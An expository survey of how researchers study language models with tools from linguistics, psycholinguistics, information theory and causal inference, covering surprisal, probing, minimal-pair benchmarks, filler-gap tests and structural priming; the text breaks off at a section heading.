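# Studying language models with methods from linguistics, psycholinguistics, information theory and causal inference

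## What each field contributes and the concepts needed

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Engineers choose the network's design and how it learns, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network prefers one word to another, so researchers have to look for those rules by experiment. Many of their methods come from four older fields. Computational linguists annotate text and state hypotheses about grammar precisely enough for a computer to test. Psycholinguists run controlled experiments on how people understand, produce and learn language. Information theory is the mathematics of uncertainty and signals, and causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what causes what.

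*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of methods from these fields to study neural networks back to work such as Jeffrey Elman's in 1991, which followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Later researchers trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict a linguistic property from a network's internal states. Barez and colleagues date the peak of the probing studies to between 2016 and 2019.

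Given "the keys to the cabinet", a model correctly continues with "are", since the verb must agree with its subject, "keys", and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". The model may be tracking the subject, or it may be copying word sequences that are common in its training text. The example comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg's *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), which also shows that a good overall score is weak evidence that a model tracks the subject. A network given only the nouns before each verb in Wikipedia sentences still chose correctly between singular and plural about 95% of the time, because sentences are often short and the subject is often right next to the verb.

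A computational linguist would train a probe on text with every subject marked, to test whether the model's internal values distinguish subjects from other nouns. A psycholinguist would write sets of sentences that vary the two nouns independently and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" in each. An information theorist would measure how many bits of information the internal values carry about the subject's grammatical number. Someone trained in causal inference would replace some of the model's internal values with those it produces for "the key to the cabinet" and check whether the verb changes.

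The question may not have a single answer. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, found two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found that small models also change their behaviour during training. The models first favoured the more frequent verb form, then the form that suits the word just before the verb, and only after that became more accurate on all types of sentence. So it is roughly right to say that the models copy common sequences early in training. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the later improvement reflects a general rule or just longer sequences.

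### Inside the network

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the models that Michaelov and Arnett used, for example, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two. To calculate the probability of a word with several tokens, a researcher multiplies together the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each head learns its own pattern of what to fetch. Its feed-forward part, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector they received, a process that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026)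 writes as a sum. With slightly simplified notation:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector for one token after layer ℓ. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input, and a representation is the vector of activations that stands for a token or sentence at a given layer. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training. In the example, the network predicts the verb from the residual stream at "cabinet", the last token it has seen. If it uses the plural of "keys", at least one attention head must have carried that information to "cabinet", which narrows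 the search for the mechanism.

### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

The surprisal of a word w in a context C is the negative logarithm of its probability:

S(w | C) = −log₂ P(w | C)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a word that is certain has 0 bits. Psycholinguists used surprisal before anyone applied it to transformers, because readers tend to slow down at words with high surprisal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "butter", which is less surprising after "bread and" than after "socks and".

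Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that could come next:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 1/2 after "the keys to the cabinet", "were" 1/4, and "is" and "in" 1/8 each. The entropy is 1.75 bits. The maximum for four options is 2 bits, when all are equally likely. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) used entropy to measure uncertainty when models rated items on a scale, and found that it tended to separate the truly ambiguous items from the easier ones.

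Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning something else:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

If half the subjects in a set of sentences are singular and half plural, the subject's number has an entropy of 1 bit. If the activations at "cabinet" always allow a guess that is 90% certain, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry roughly 0.53 bits about the subject's number. This doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

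Surprisal becomes evidence about grammar through a short piece of algebra, which Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, work through on "The old man the walls". The sentence is grammatical, but only if "man" is a verb. Call that reading X. Since "the walls" could hardly follow otherwise, its probability is close to P(w | X, C) × P(X | C), and taking logarithms splits the surprisal in two:

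S(w | C) ≈ −log₂ P(w | X, C) − log₂ P(X | C)

In "The old manned the walls", the verb is unmistakable. The first term barely differs between the two sentences, so almost all the difference in surprisal comes from the second, which measures how probable the context makes the verb reading. With invented numbers, if "the walls" has probability 1/4 after a verb, and the verb reading has probability 1/64 after "The old man", the surprisal is 2 + 6 = 8 bits. After "The old manned", it is 2 bits. So a researcher who sees only output probabilities can learn something about the structure a model assigns to a sentence.

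The inference does not identify the mechanism, though. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found that different models computed superficially similar surprisal values in very different ways, and that the probabilities of likely next words fluctuated widely from layer to layer. To explain how a model produced a surprisal value, researchers need to study causes inside the model.

### Observing and intervening

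Feder, Keith and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, explain the causal vocabulary with an online forum whose users can show a female or a male icon. Posts with the female icon get fewer likes, and the question is whether the icon causes this. The icon is the treatment, the variable whose effect we want to know, and the number of likes is the outcome. A confounder is a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. The topic of the post could be a confounder. If users with the female icon write more often about subjects that are less popular with the wider audience, their posts would get fewer likes whichever icon they showed. The counterfactual is the number of likes the same post would have received with the other icon.

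Before calculating anything, the analyst must choose an estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. A common one is the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is the number of likes a post would get with the female icon and Y(0) the number with the male icon. No post has both icons, so only one of these numbers can be observed for each post. Analysts can assign icons at random, so that the icon doesn't depend on the post's topic. Otherwise, they compare posts that match on the confounders and have to assume that they have measured all of them.

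Assigning icons by coin flip is an intervention because someone sets the variable, whereas looking up which icons users chose is observation. In causal notation, P(Y | T = 1) describes the outcome among posts that had the female icon, and P(Y | do(T = 1)) describes the outcome if someone gave every post that icon. Confounding can make the two differ widely.

Inside a network, too, a layer can predict the verb without affecting it. A probe may read the subject's number from a layer with high accuracy, yet an earlier layer could be sending that information both to this layer and, by another route, to the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two estimands, or quantities to be estimated. A probe estimates whether a property is decodable, not how much the output changes when someone changes the activations. The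 paper also considers whether a quantity is identifiable, meaning whether the evidence can single out one answer. Probe accuracy alone cannot identify an effect on the output. The paper's scheme follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactual.

*Large Language Models and Causality*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes two places where researchers can intervene. They can change the input and record how the output changes, or they can look for mediators, the internal states through which a change in the input affects the output.

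### How a network differs from a human subject

The forum's analysts cannot observe both outcomes for the same case, but researchers studying networks can. They can run a sentence, reset the network, and run the sentence again with a single activation altered. A human participant can read a sentence for the first time only once. Researchers can also read and overwrite every internal value, and train the network afresh on different text. Training is cheap for small models. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, put the electricity for training one at home at about 36 cents.

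Interventions on activations can still violate consistency, a condition listed by Feder and colleagues that fails when a treatment has several hidden versions with different effects. "Make this activation plural" is such a treatment, since many different vectors could count as plural, and two of them may affect the verb by different amounts.

These advantages have led some psycholinguists to treat language models as model organisms, the role that rats play in neurophysiology. Trott makes the case for this in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*. A rat has a visual system, so scientists can record from its neurons or disable them to learn about vision. No other animal has anything directly comparable to human language, and researchers can't perform surgery on healthy people to study it. A language model produces language, and researchers can inspect or disable any unit in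 it.

The obvious objection to using language models to study human language is that they differ from people. Wilcox and colleagues estimate that a child is exposed to about 11 million words a year, while the GPT-2 model they tested was trained on some 8 billion tokens. Trott adds that a model receives text already divided into tokens, while an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. The workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), *NeuroAI and Beyond*, calls current models biologically, cognitively and developmentally implausible. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that such models learn "impossible" languages, with rules no human language has, as readily as real ones, and so cannot inform the study of the human language faculty in any meaningful way.

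Futrell and Mahowald dispute the evidence, citing experiments from a paper they co-wrote in which every impossible variant was harder for models to learn than English. The linguist Philip Resnik imagines aliens that learned language by reading everything ever written, and asks why their brains should work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that perhaps they don't, but that a scientist would still learn a lot by examining them.

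How much one could learn from language models about human language depends on the claim. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show one way a thing could come about, from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism really at work. Their example of a how-possibly explanation is the economist Thomas Schelling's grid of counters, where segregated blocks form even when a counter moves only if fewer than about a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The grid resembles no real city, but it undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice. Similarly, a network that learns grammatical agreement from text, with no grammar built in, can count against the claim that such learning is impossible. Suzuki and Sugawara judge that current models fall short of a how-actually explanation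 of human language. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, are more sceptical and call the help that models give at present "quite limited".

This objection doesn't apply to studying a network for its own sake, as much of the research does. But that research faces a similar objection, because the network studied is seldom the one people use.

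### What access each method needs

| Method | Access it needs | Use on "the keys to the cabinet are" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence experiments; comparison with human reading | Output probabilities | Compare the surprisal of "are" and "is" |
| Probes; measures of information | Activations, to read | Predict the subject's number from the vector at "cabinet" |
| Activation patching; mediation analysis | Activations, to read and overwrite | Insert values from "the key to the cabinet" and check the verb |
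| Studies of training choices | Training records: the text, its order, saved copies of the network | Relate the first correct "are" to the text seen by then |
| Training on controlled text | The means to retrain | Remove a type of sentence, train again, repeat the test |

The strongest models of 2026, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. Outsiders can only send them text and get back text, sometimes with token probabilities. That is enough for the top row at best, and even exact repetition is uncertain, because *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites findings that OpenAI's models may change within a single version. Anyone can download the finished network of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, which is enough for the next two rows. Researchers who need training records depend on a few fully open families, chiefly Pythia, from the non-profit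 EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI.

Most of this work therefore uses small open models. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to the white mouse in vaccine research, and says results from it should carry over easily to most larger models. But it also gives as a reason for using GPT-2 that stronger models might master impossible languages through memorization alone, which weakens the case that the results would carry over. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that companies and laboratories build models for their own commercial or research purposes, so even the full set of available models is not a representative sample of the models that could exist.

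## Sentence experiments with minimal pairs, factorial designs and priming

Sentence experiments on language models take their design from reading studies. In one common kind of reading study, a participant presses a key to reveal each word of a sentence, and the time until the next press is the reading time for that word. The experimenter writes each sentence in several versions, or conditions, that differ only in the property under study. The versions of one sentence make up an item, and a study has a few dozen items. Each item has a critical word, or a region of several words, where reading times should differ between conditions. Experiments on language models measure surprisal at the critical word instead of reading time.

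Wilcox and colleagues give an example that varies two parts of the sentence "As the doctor studied the book, the nurse walked into the office." Leaving out "As", the second clause, or both gives three more conditions. "As the doctor studied the book." is incomplete, so the full stop should have higher surprisal with "As" than without it. "The doctor studied the book, the nurse walked into the office" lacks a conjunction, so the second clause should have higher surprisal without "As" than with it. GPT-2's surprisals matched the first prediction in 95.7% of items and the second in all of them. Random probabilities would match each prediction about half the time.

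Both predictions compare the same stretch of text across two conditions. Rare words have higher surprisal than common ones, and longer regions have higher total surprisal because they contain more tokens. These differences would obscure the effect in a comparison between a full stop and a clause, but they cancel when the words are the same. The words should vary across items, because a model could pass on any one sentence just because of its particular wording.

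### From agreement to test suites

The simplest design has two conditions, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, which form a minimal pair. In 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg compared singular and plural verbs this way to study agreement. In 2018, Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen generated pairs from templates and compared the probabilities of whole sentences. The networks of the time did little better than chance on pairs such as "The farmer that the parents love swims" and "The farmer that the parents love swim".

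*Neural language models as psycholinguistic subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) tested a wider range of structures and compared four networks. Three were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. The fourth was trained on sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. The two LSTMs with large training sets kept track of unfinished structures over long stretches of text about as well as the fourth network. The third LSTM, trained on the same small dataset as the fourth network but without the annotations, did so weakly or not at all.

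Two collections made such experiments routine. SyntaxGym is a website where researchers share factorial experiments like the one about the doctor, typically with 20 to 40 items, four conditions and two predictions. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs generated from templates. Its makers checked a sample of the pairs with human raters. According to *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a majority of raters agreed with the label for 96.4% of the sampled pairs, but individual raters agreed in only 88.6% of their judgements. A model that scores above 90% therefore agrees with the labels more often than a typical rater did.

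Newer benchmarks extend minimal pairs beyond English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) uses a program to build more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages from grammatically annotated text, all of them testing agreement. For *QFrBLiMP* (2025), annotators instead wrote the pairs from an official grammar of Quebec French, and the paper compares 77 open models with the annotators' majority choice. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests a rarer phenomenon in 33 languages, the need of words like "anymore" and "ever" for a suitable environment, most often a negation. For example, "She does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not.

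They also trained a 5-gram model, which uses counts of word sequences to predict each word from the four before it, and separated the pairs it got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent and averaged over languages, of some of the twelve multilingual models in Güven and colleagues' paper.

| Model | All pairs | Pairs the 5-gram gets right | Pairs the 5-gram gets wrong |
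|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 27 billion parameters | 97.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 96.8 | 97.9 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 94.6 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 90.9 | 93.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 87.9 | 92.5 | 79.4 |
| 5-gram | 63.2 | 100 | 0 |

The last two columns are more informative than the first, because counting short sequences is enough for 63% of the pairs and part of any model's score might come from that alone. Those two columns differ by 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma and 2.8 for the largest, which is good evidence that the larger model's success does not depend on short word sequences. All twelve models score above 98% on English but average about 78% on Icelandic. On the 28 languages that the suite shares with MultiBLiMP, six models averaged 89.7% on these words and 94.4% on agreement. The rarity of words like "ever" may explain this gap.

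A larger model can score lower than a smaller one. On Popa and colleagues' Romanian minimal pairs, people chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. A Romanian GPT-2 with 124 million parameters scored 90%, while two multilingual models with seven and nine billion parameters scored 82%. On a larger second set, the gap shrank to three or four points.

When models score near the ceiling, some of the remaining errors come from faulty test pairs. Güven and colleagues asked people to review samples in 17 languages, and 61 of 638 judgements flagged a pair as lacking the intended contrast. For English, the rate was 30%. The rate in the whole suite was probably lower, because the samples deliberately included the pairs that models got most badly wrong. The team corrected or discarded the faulty pairs. All these rankings leave out the strongest closed models.

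### Filler-gap dependencies and the licensing interaction

In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" is understood as the object of "devoured", and the usual object position after the verb is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty position the gap, and each requires the other. Replacing "what" with "that" leaves "devoured" without an object, while keeping "what" and adding an object after the verb gives it one too many. This dependency is a harder test than agreement because a model has to learn about a word that is missing.

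Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, crossed the two properties in a factorial design. Here is a simplified version with invented surprisals:

| Beginning of the sentence | Critical word | Grammatical? | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know that the lion devoured | it | yes | 4 bits |
| I know what the lion devoured | it | no | 12 bits |
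| I know that the lion devoured | full stop | no | 9 bits |
| I know what the lion devoured | full stop | yes | 3 bits |

When an object is present, "what" raises surprisal by 12 − 4 = 8 bits. When the object is missing, it changes surprisal by 3 − 9 = −6 bits. The licensing interaction is the difference between these two effects:

(12 − 4) − (3 − 9) = 14 bits

Taken alone, the 8-bit difference in the first comparison could mean that the model has linked "what" to a gap, or that "what" is an unusual continuation of "I know" and makes whatever comes later harder to predict. If only the second explanation were true, "what" would also raise the surprisal of the full stop by 8 bits, and the interaction would be 8 − 8 = 0. A general tendency to give missing objects high surprisal also cancels, because it affects the last two rows equally. The interaction therefore measures only an effect of "what"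 that depends on whether the object is present.

The simplified version might still give a positive interaction without any link between filler and gap. If a model had learned that sentences tend to end soon after "what", it would give the full stop a higher probability and "it" a lower one, which would make the interaction positive. In the original experiments, the critical region is a phrase such as "at sunrise", which follows the object or the gap in all four conditions. A tendency to end the sentence early would raise the surprisal of that phrase both with and without a gap, so the effect would cancel out of the interaction.

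Wilcox and colleagues tested two large LSTMs and found significant interactions between filler and gap for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition. A 5-gram model showed an interaction of exactly zero in all three positions. Inserting up to a dozen words between the filler and the gap did not consistently weaken the LSTMs' interaction. A second gap earlier in the sentence reduced it, which is the correct behavior because one filler normally licenses one gap. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) reports that typical models show an interaction of about 4 bits in simple sentences.

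The same measure can test whether a model has learned that grammar bars gaps from certain positions, which linguists call islands. A clause that begins with "after" is an island, so "I know what the guard left after the lion devoured at sunrise" is ungrammatical. If a model has learned the restriction, the interaction should fall towards zero inside the island. In the 2018 study, it fell for three of the four types of island, but not for subjects. In their later work on GPT-2, Wilcox and colleagues found that the model fell short on sentences such as "I know what you burned after reading yesterday", where, as an exception, one filler licenses two gaps.

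A single total doesn't show whether a model has learned both halves of the dependency or only one. The 14 bits in the example came from effects of 8 and 6 bits, but effects of 14 and 0 would give the same total. A model with effects of 14 and 0 would have learned that "what" makes an object unlikely, but not that a gap needs a filler. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) therefore reports the two effects separately.

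### Why items count as a random sample

Statistics are necessary even though a language model normally gives the same surprisal each time it processes the same sentence. An experiment with 21 items is meant to show how the model treats fillers and gaps in general, and those items are only a sample of the enormous number that someone could have written. An average interaction of 2 bits could come from 21 items with about 2 bits each, or from one outlier with 42 bits and twenty items with none. Only the first pattern would be likely to recur with new sentences.

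A mixed-effects model is a regression that separates the effects of the conditions from the variation between items. For the filler-gap design it has this form:

surprisal = β₀ + β₁ · filler + β₂ · object + β₃ · (filler × object) + uᵢ + error

The variable "filler" is +½ for "what" and −½ for "that", and "object" is +½ when the object is present and −½ when it is missing. With this coding, β₃ is the licensing interaction, which is 14 bits in the invented example. The coefficients β are fixed effects, the same for every item. The random effect uᵢ is the amount by which item i lies above or below the average in all its conditions, for instance because it contains rare words. The regression treats these amounts as draws from a normal distribution, estimates their spread, and tests whether β₃ is large compared with the remaining variation.

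Researchers can also include a random slope, which lets the size of an effect vary from item to item. Wilcox and colleagues left slopes out because each item gave only one measurement per condition. In a human experiment, the participants are a second random sample, so the statistical model includes a separate term for them. Studies that pool several language models can treat those models the same way, though a handful of models that share much of their training text are a poor random sample.

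### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

An experimenter can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared this method with measuring the model's probabilities directly in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). Models' answers to questions about sentences were generally worse than the judgements derived from their probabilities, and the two agreed less as the questions moved further from next-word prediction. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to learn the rule.

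In at least one public disagreement, the choice of method determined the result. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three models for grammaticality judgements and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to sentences testing the same phenomena, and found that the results largely matched human judgements.

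The reply also has a gap, because people made explicit judgements and the models did not. A person may miss the error in "The key to the cabinets are rusty" when reading too quickly, yet reject the sentence when asked about it. Probabilities show which distinctions affect a model's predictions, while answers to direct questions show which distinctions it can report. Probabilities are better evidence of what a network has learned about grammar.

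Katz also gives practical reasons to prefer probabilities. Generated explanations may be rationalizations, and a single answer omits the model's uncertainty. But he warns of surface form competition, in which a model divides the probability of one answer among its spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so the correct answer can score lower than a wrong one with fewer variants. Minimal pairs mostly avoid this problem because the experimenter fixes both sentences in advance.

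### Ungrammatical or merely unlikely

"The iron threw the hero to the chocolate" is grammatical but makes no sense. A model may well give it a lower probability than an ungrammatical sentence about something ordinary, such as "She drinks milk anymore". If so, no probability threshold could classify both sentences correctly. Critics conclude that a model's probabilities do not amount to a notion of grammaticality.

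*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), by Hu, Levy and colleagues, argues that the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its meaning as well as on its form. Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with unrelated meanings should therefore overlap in probability, and they did in about 280,000 English and Chinese pairs. The two sentences of a minimal pair have nearly the same meaning, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects form.

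Length and word frequency are easier to correct for. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, subtracts the probability that a sentence would have if its words appeared independently at their usual rates, then divides by the number of tokens:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(words independently)) / number of tokens

In an invented example, one sentence has 5 tokens and a log probability of −40, or −60 if its words are treated as independent, so its SLOR is 20/5 = 4. A second sentence has 8 tokens, and the corresponding log probabilities are −60 and −100, so its SLOR is 40/8 = 5. The first sentence is more probable, but the second has the higher SLOR, which adjusts for length and word frequency. Popa and colleagues used SLOR on the Romanian pairs, citing earlier work in which it predicted people's ratings better than several other whole-sentence scores.

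Even after a perfect correction, a forced choice between two sentences would show only which one is better, not whether the other is ungrammatical. This problem also affects human data. Popa and colleagues included 20 pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but one was more natural. People chose the more natural sentence 97.1% of the time, about as often as they chose the grammatical sentence in pairs with an ungrammatical one (96%). Wilcox and colleagues avoided the problem by claiming only that their networks had learned a statistical dependency between fillers and gaps. They did not try to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The probabilities cannot support a stronger claim without assumptions about how grammar affects them.

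### Structural priming

Structural priming measures how one sentence affects the next, whereas the tests so far measure how a model treats one sentence at a time. English can describe a transfer with a prepositional object ("The boy threw the ball to the dog") or a double object ("The boy threw the dog the ball"). The psychologist Kathryn Bock showed in 1986 that people tend to reuse whichever structure they have just encountered, even when they describe a different event. Since the earlier and later sentences need not share any content words, psycholinguists take the effect as evidence that people represent structure separately from words.

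*Structural Persistence in Language Models* (Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) summarises several further patterns of priming in people. Priming is stronger when the two sentences share a verb, when the first sentence (the prime) uses the rarer structure, and after repeated exposure. It tends to fade as other material intervenes. A nonsense sentence such as "The waitress brunks the book to the monk" primes about as well as a normal one. One explanation for priming is that a structure stays active for a short time. Another is that people learn a little from every sentence and adjust their later expectations.

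#### Priming by further training

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, based their method on the learning account. They trained each of 75 existing LSTMs a little further on 20 sentences with one structure, then measured how far surprisal fell on 50 new sentences. If training on structure X lowers the surprisal of structure Y, the network presumably represents the two as similar. Surprisal can fall further when it starts high, so they removed that effect with a regression.

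Most of the sentences contained relative clauses, such as "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country". Surprisal fell most for new sentences with the same structure. It also fell more for other types of relative clause than for sentences with nearly the same words but no relative clause, such as "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country". The LSTMs seemed to group all relative clauses together, with subgroups for passive clauses and for clauses without "that".

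In a control experiment, Prasad and colleagues gave the same 20 sentences to networks with no previous training and found the broad grouping there too, so that part of the result did not depend on prior training. The grouping probably appeared because every sentence without a relative clause contained "and", while no sentence with a relative clause did. Prior training did strengthen the narrower groupings, although networks trained on 20 million tokens showed weaker groupings than those trained on 2 million.

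Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the priming test with two models that could not be using sentence structure: an n-gram model that counts sequences of up to four words, and an LSTM that received its 20 extra sentences with the words in random order. For six of the seven sentence types, each model showed significantly more priming within a type than between types. Their effects were smaller than the original ones, but the original study had set no minimum size for a meaningful effect. Kodner and Gupta suggest that word order and similar vocabulary together explain the result. They show that this test could not detect structure in the LSTMs, but not that the LSTMs lacked it.

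#### Priming without changing the network

Sinclair and colleagues left the weights alone and put the prime directly before the target sentence. For a target with structure X, they compared a prime of the same structure with a prime that has the same content in the alternative structure Y:

priming effect = log P(target X | prime X) − log P(target X | prime Y)

If the log probability of the target is −40 after a matching prime and −42 after a non-matching one, the priming effect is the difference, 2. With natural logarithms, this means the target is about 7.4 times as probable after the matching prime. Because the target is the same in both conditions, subtracting cancels out how rare it is overall.

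A positive effect for one structure is not enough to show structural priming, because a double-object prime might raise the probability of every later sentence, whatever its structure. This general boost would make the effect positive for double-object targets and negative for prepositional ones. Adding the two effects cancels the boost and gives the interaction of a 2×2 design that crosses prime structure with target structure. Sinclair and colleagues took positive effects for both structures as the clearest sign of priming.

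Their collection has about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets. In the core set, the two sentences share no nouns or verbs and are unrelated in meaning, and the sentences about transfers share no words. A prime might be "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" and its target "The professor sent the band the tea". In GPT-2 Large, the target was more probable after the matching prime than after the other prime in 72.1% of cases for double objects, 65.4% for prepositional objects, 81.0% for passives and 60.5% for actives. Of the eleven models the study compared by family or size, only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL showed positive effects for all four structures.

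Priming in GPT-2 Large grew with each additional prime and weakened as other sentences came between prime and target, much as in people. With nonsense primes, the effect disappeared or reversed for actives and prepositional objects, and shrank for passives and double objects. Priming in the model therefore depends more on meaning than priming in people appears to.

#### Shared words and rare structures

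In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) applied the measure to larger models, including 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral, and found that priming was more lopsided than in GPT-2. On the core set, only 26% to 38% of sentences showed priming in both directions. Sentences with a strong effect for one structure tended to have a weak or negative effect for the other, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.77.

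Part of that correlation is built into the measure. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" have the same first four words. A prime's influence on those words raises the effect for one target and lowers the effect for the other by the same amount. Jumelet and colleagues therefore calculated the effect for each token and summed the effects only from the point where the targets diverge. For the chat version of Llama-2, this weakened the correlation from −0.76 to −0.52. Whole-sentence scores thus exaggerate the imbalance, but some of it remains when the shared words are excluded.

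A mixed-effects model then showed that shared words were the strongest predictor of the size of the effect. Sharing a verb increased the effect, as in people, but so did sharing a preposition or a word like "the", which makes little or no difference in human experiments. When the sentences shared only nouns, the boost appeared only at the repeated nouns, which looks more like an effect of word repetition than of structure. All the predictors together explained only about a quarter of the variation.

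The effect of frequency is harder to explain by repetition. Primes with higher surprisal produced more priming, as did primes whose verb appeared in its less frequent structure. For example, a double-object prime had more effect when its verb usually takes a prepositional object. Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect and usually attribute it to learning from error, in which an unexpected structure leads to a larger adjustment. That explanation cannot apply directly here, because the models' weights did not change between prime and target. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the pattern from text written by people who were subject to it, but they could not test this because they did not control the training text.

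In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) studied priming in the text that models write. They gave seven models a prime and the start of a new sentence, such as "The student sent the", and classified how the models finished it. All seven produced more double objects and more prepositional objects after a matching prime than after a prime with the other structure, an unrelated sentence or no prime. Double objects, which the models otherwise write less often, increased more in relative terms, as the inverse frequency effect predicts, but prepositional objects increased more in absolute terms.

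The new sentence was also more likely to repeat the prime's structure when it began with a noun from the prime. Pucci and colleagues connect this with coherence, but their design doesn't separate coherence from word repetition. The classifier adds some noise. It agreed with human annotators on 86% to 90% of generated sentences but was considerably less reliable for prepositional objects.

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares models' replies with those of people at the same point in a dialogue. The models' replies shared more grammatical structures with the preceding turn, but a structure's appearance in that turn did not make the models use it more. A model that relies on a small stock of common structures will overlap with almost any partner. Raw overlap therefore overstates priming, so dialogue studies also need a comparison with an unrelated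 preceding turn.

#### What a priming effect can establish

In the core set of transfer sentences, the prime and target share no words, so word repetition cannot produce the effect. The model must carry over something more general from the prime, and the simplest candidate is the order of parts of speech, such as article, noun, verb, article, noun. Sinclair and colleagues tested this by adding phrases such as "with a red bag" to one or both sentences so that the sequences no longer matched. The effect shrank in several conditions but stayed positive, which suggests that the model groups words into phrases to some degree.

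A priming effect is a difference in surprisal, so it does not identify the mechanism either. One layer might hold a vector that represents the double-object construction and makes another one more likely. Or several attention heads might each carry over one piece of information, such as whether a person or a thing came right after the verb. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change the activations the prime produces and see whether the effect on the target disappears.

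## Comparing model predictions with human reading

Surprisal theory links surprisal to reading time with a claim about people: the higher a word's surprisal, the more effort it takes to process. John Hale proposed the theory in 2001, using a parser that assigned probabilities to the possible structures of an unfinished sentence, and Roger Levy developed it in 2008. In its usual form, difficulty is proportional to surprisal:

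difficulty of w ∝ −log P(w | C)

The logarithm follows from treating comprehension as a revision of beliefs. Suppose a reader assigns a probability to every possible whole sentence, including its structure. On reading the next word, the reader rules out every possibility that doesn't contain it and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. If the remaining possibilities had a combined probability of 1/8 before the word, each becomes eight times as probable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far the new beliefs are from the old, is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is the word's surprisal.

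To test the theory, researchers need to know how probable each word is in its context. Psychologists traditionally estimated this with the cloze task, in which people complete unfinished sentences and researchers count the answers. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, note that comparing two unlikely words with this task would take many millions of participants, since hardly anyone would produce either word. A language model avoids this problem because it assigns a probability to every word.

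### The standard test

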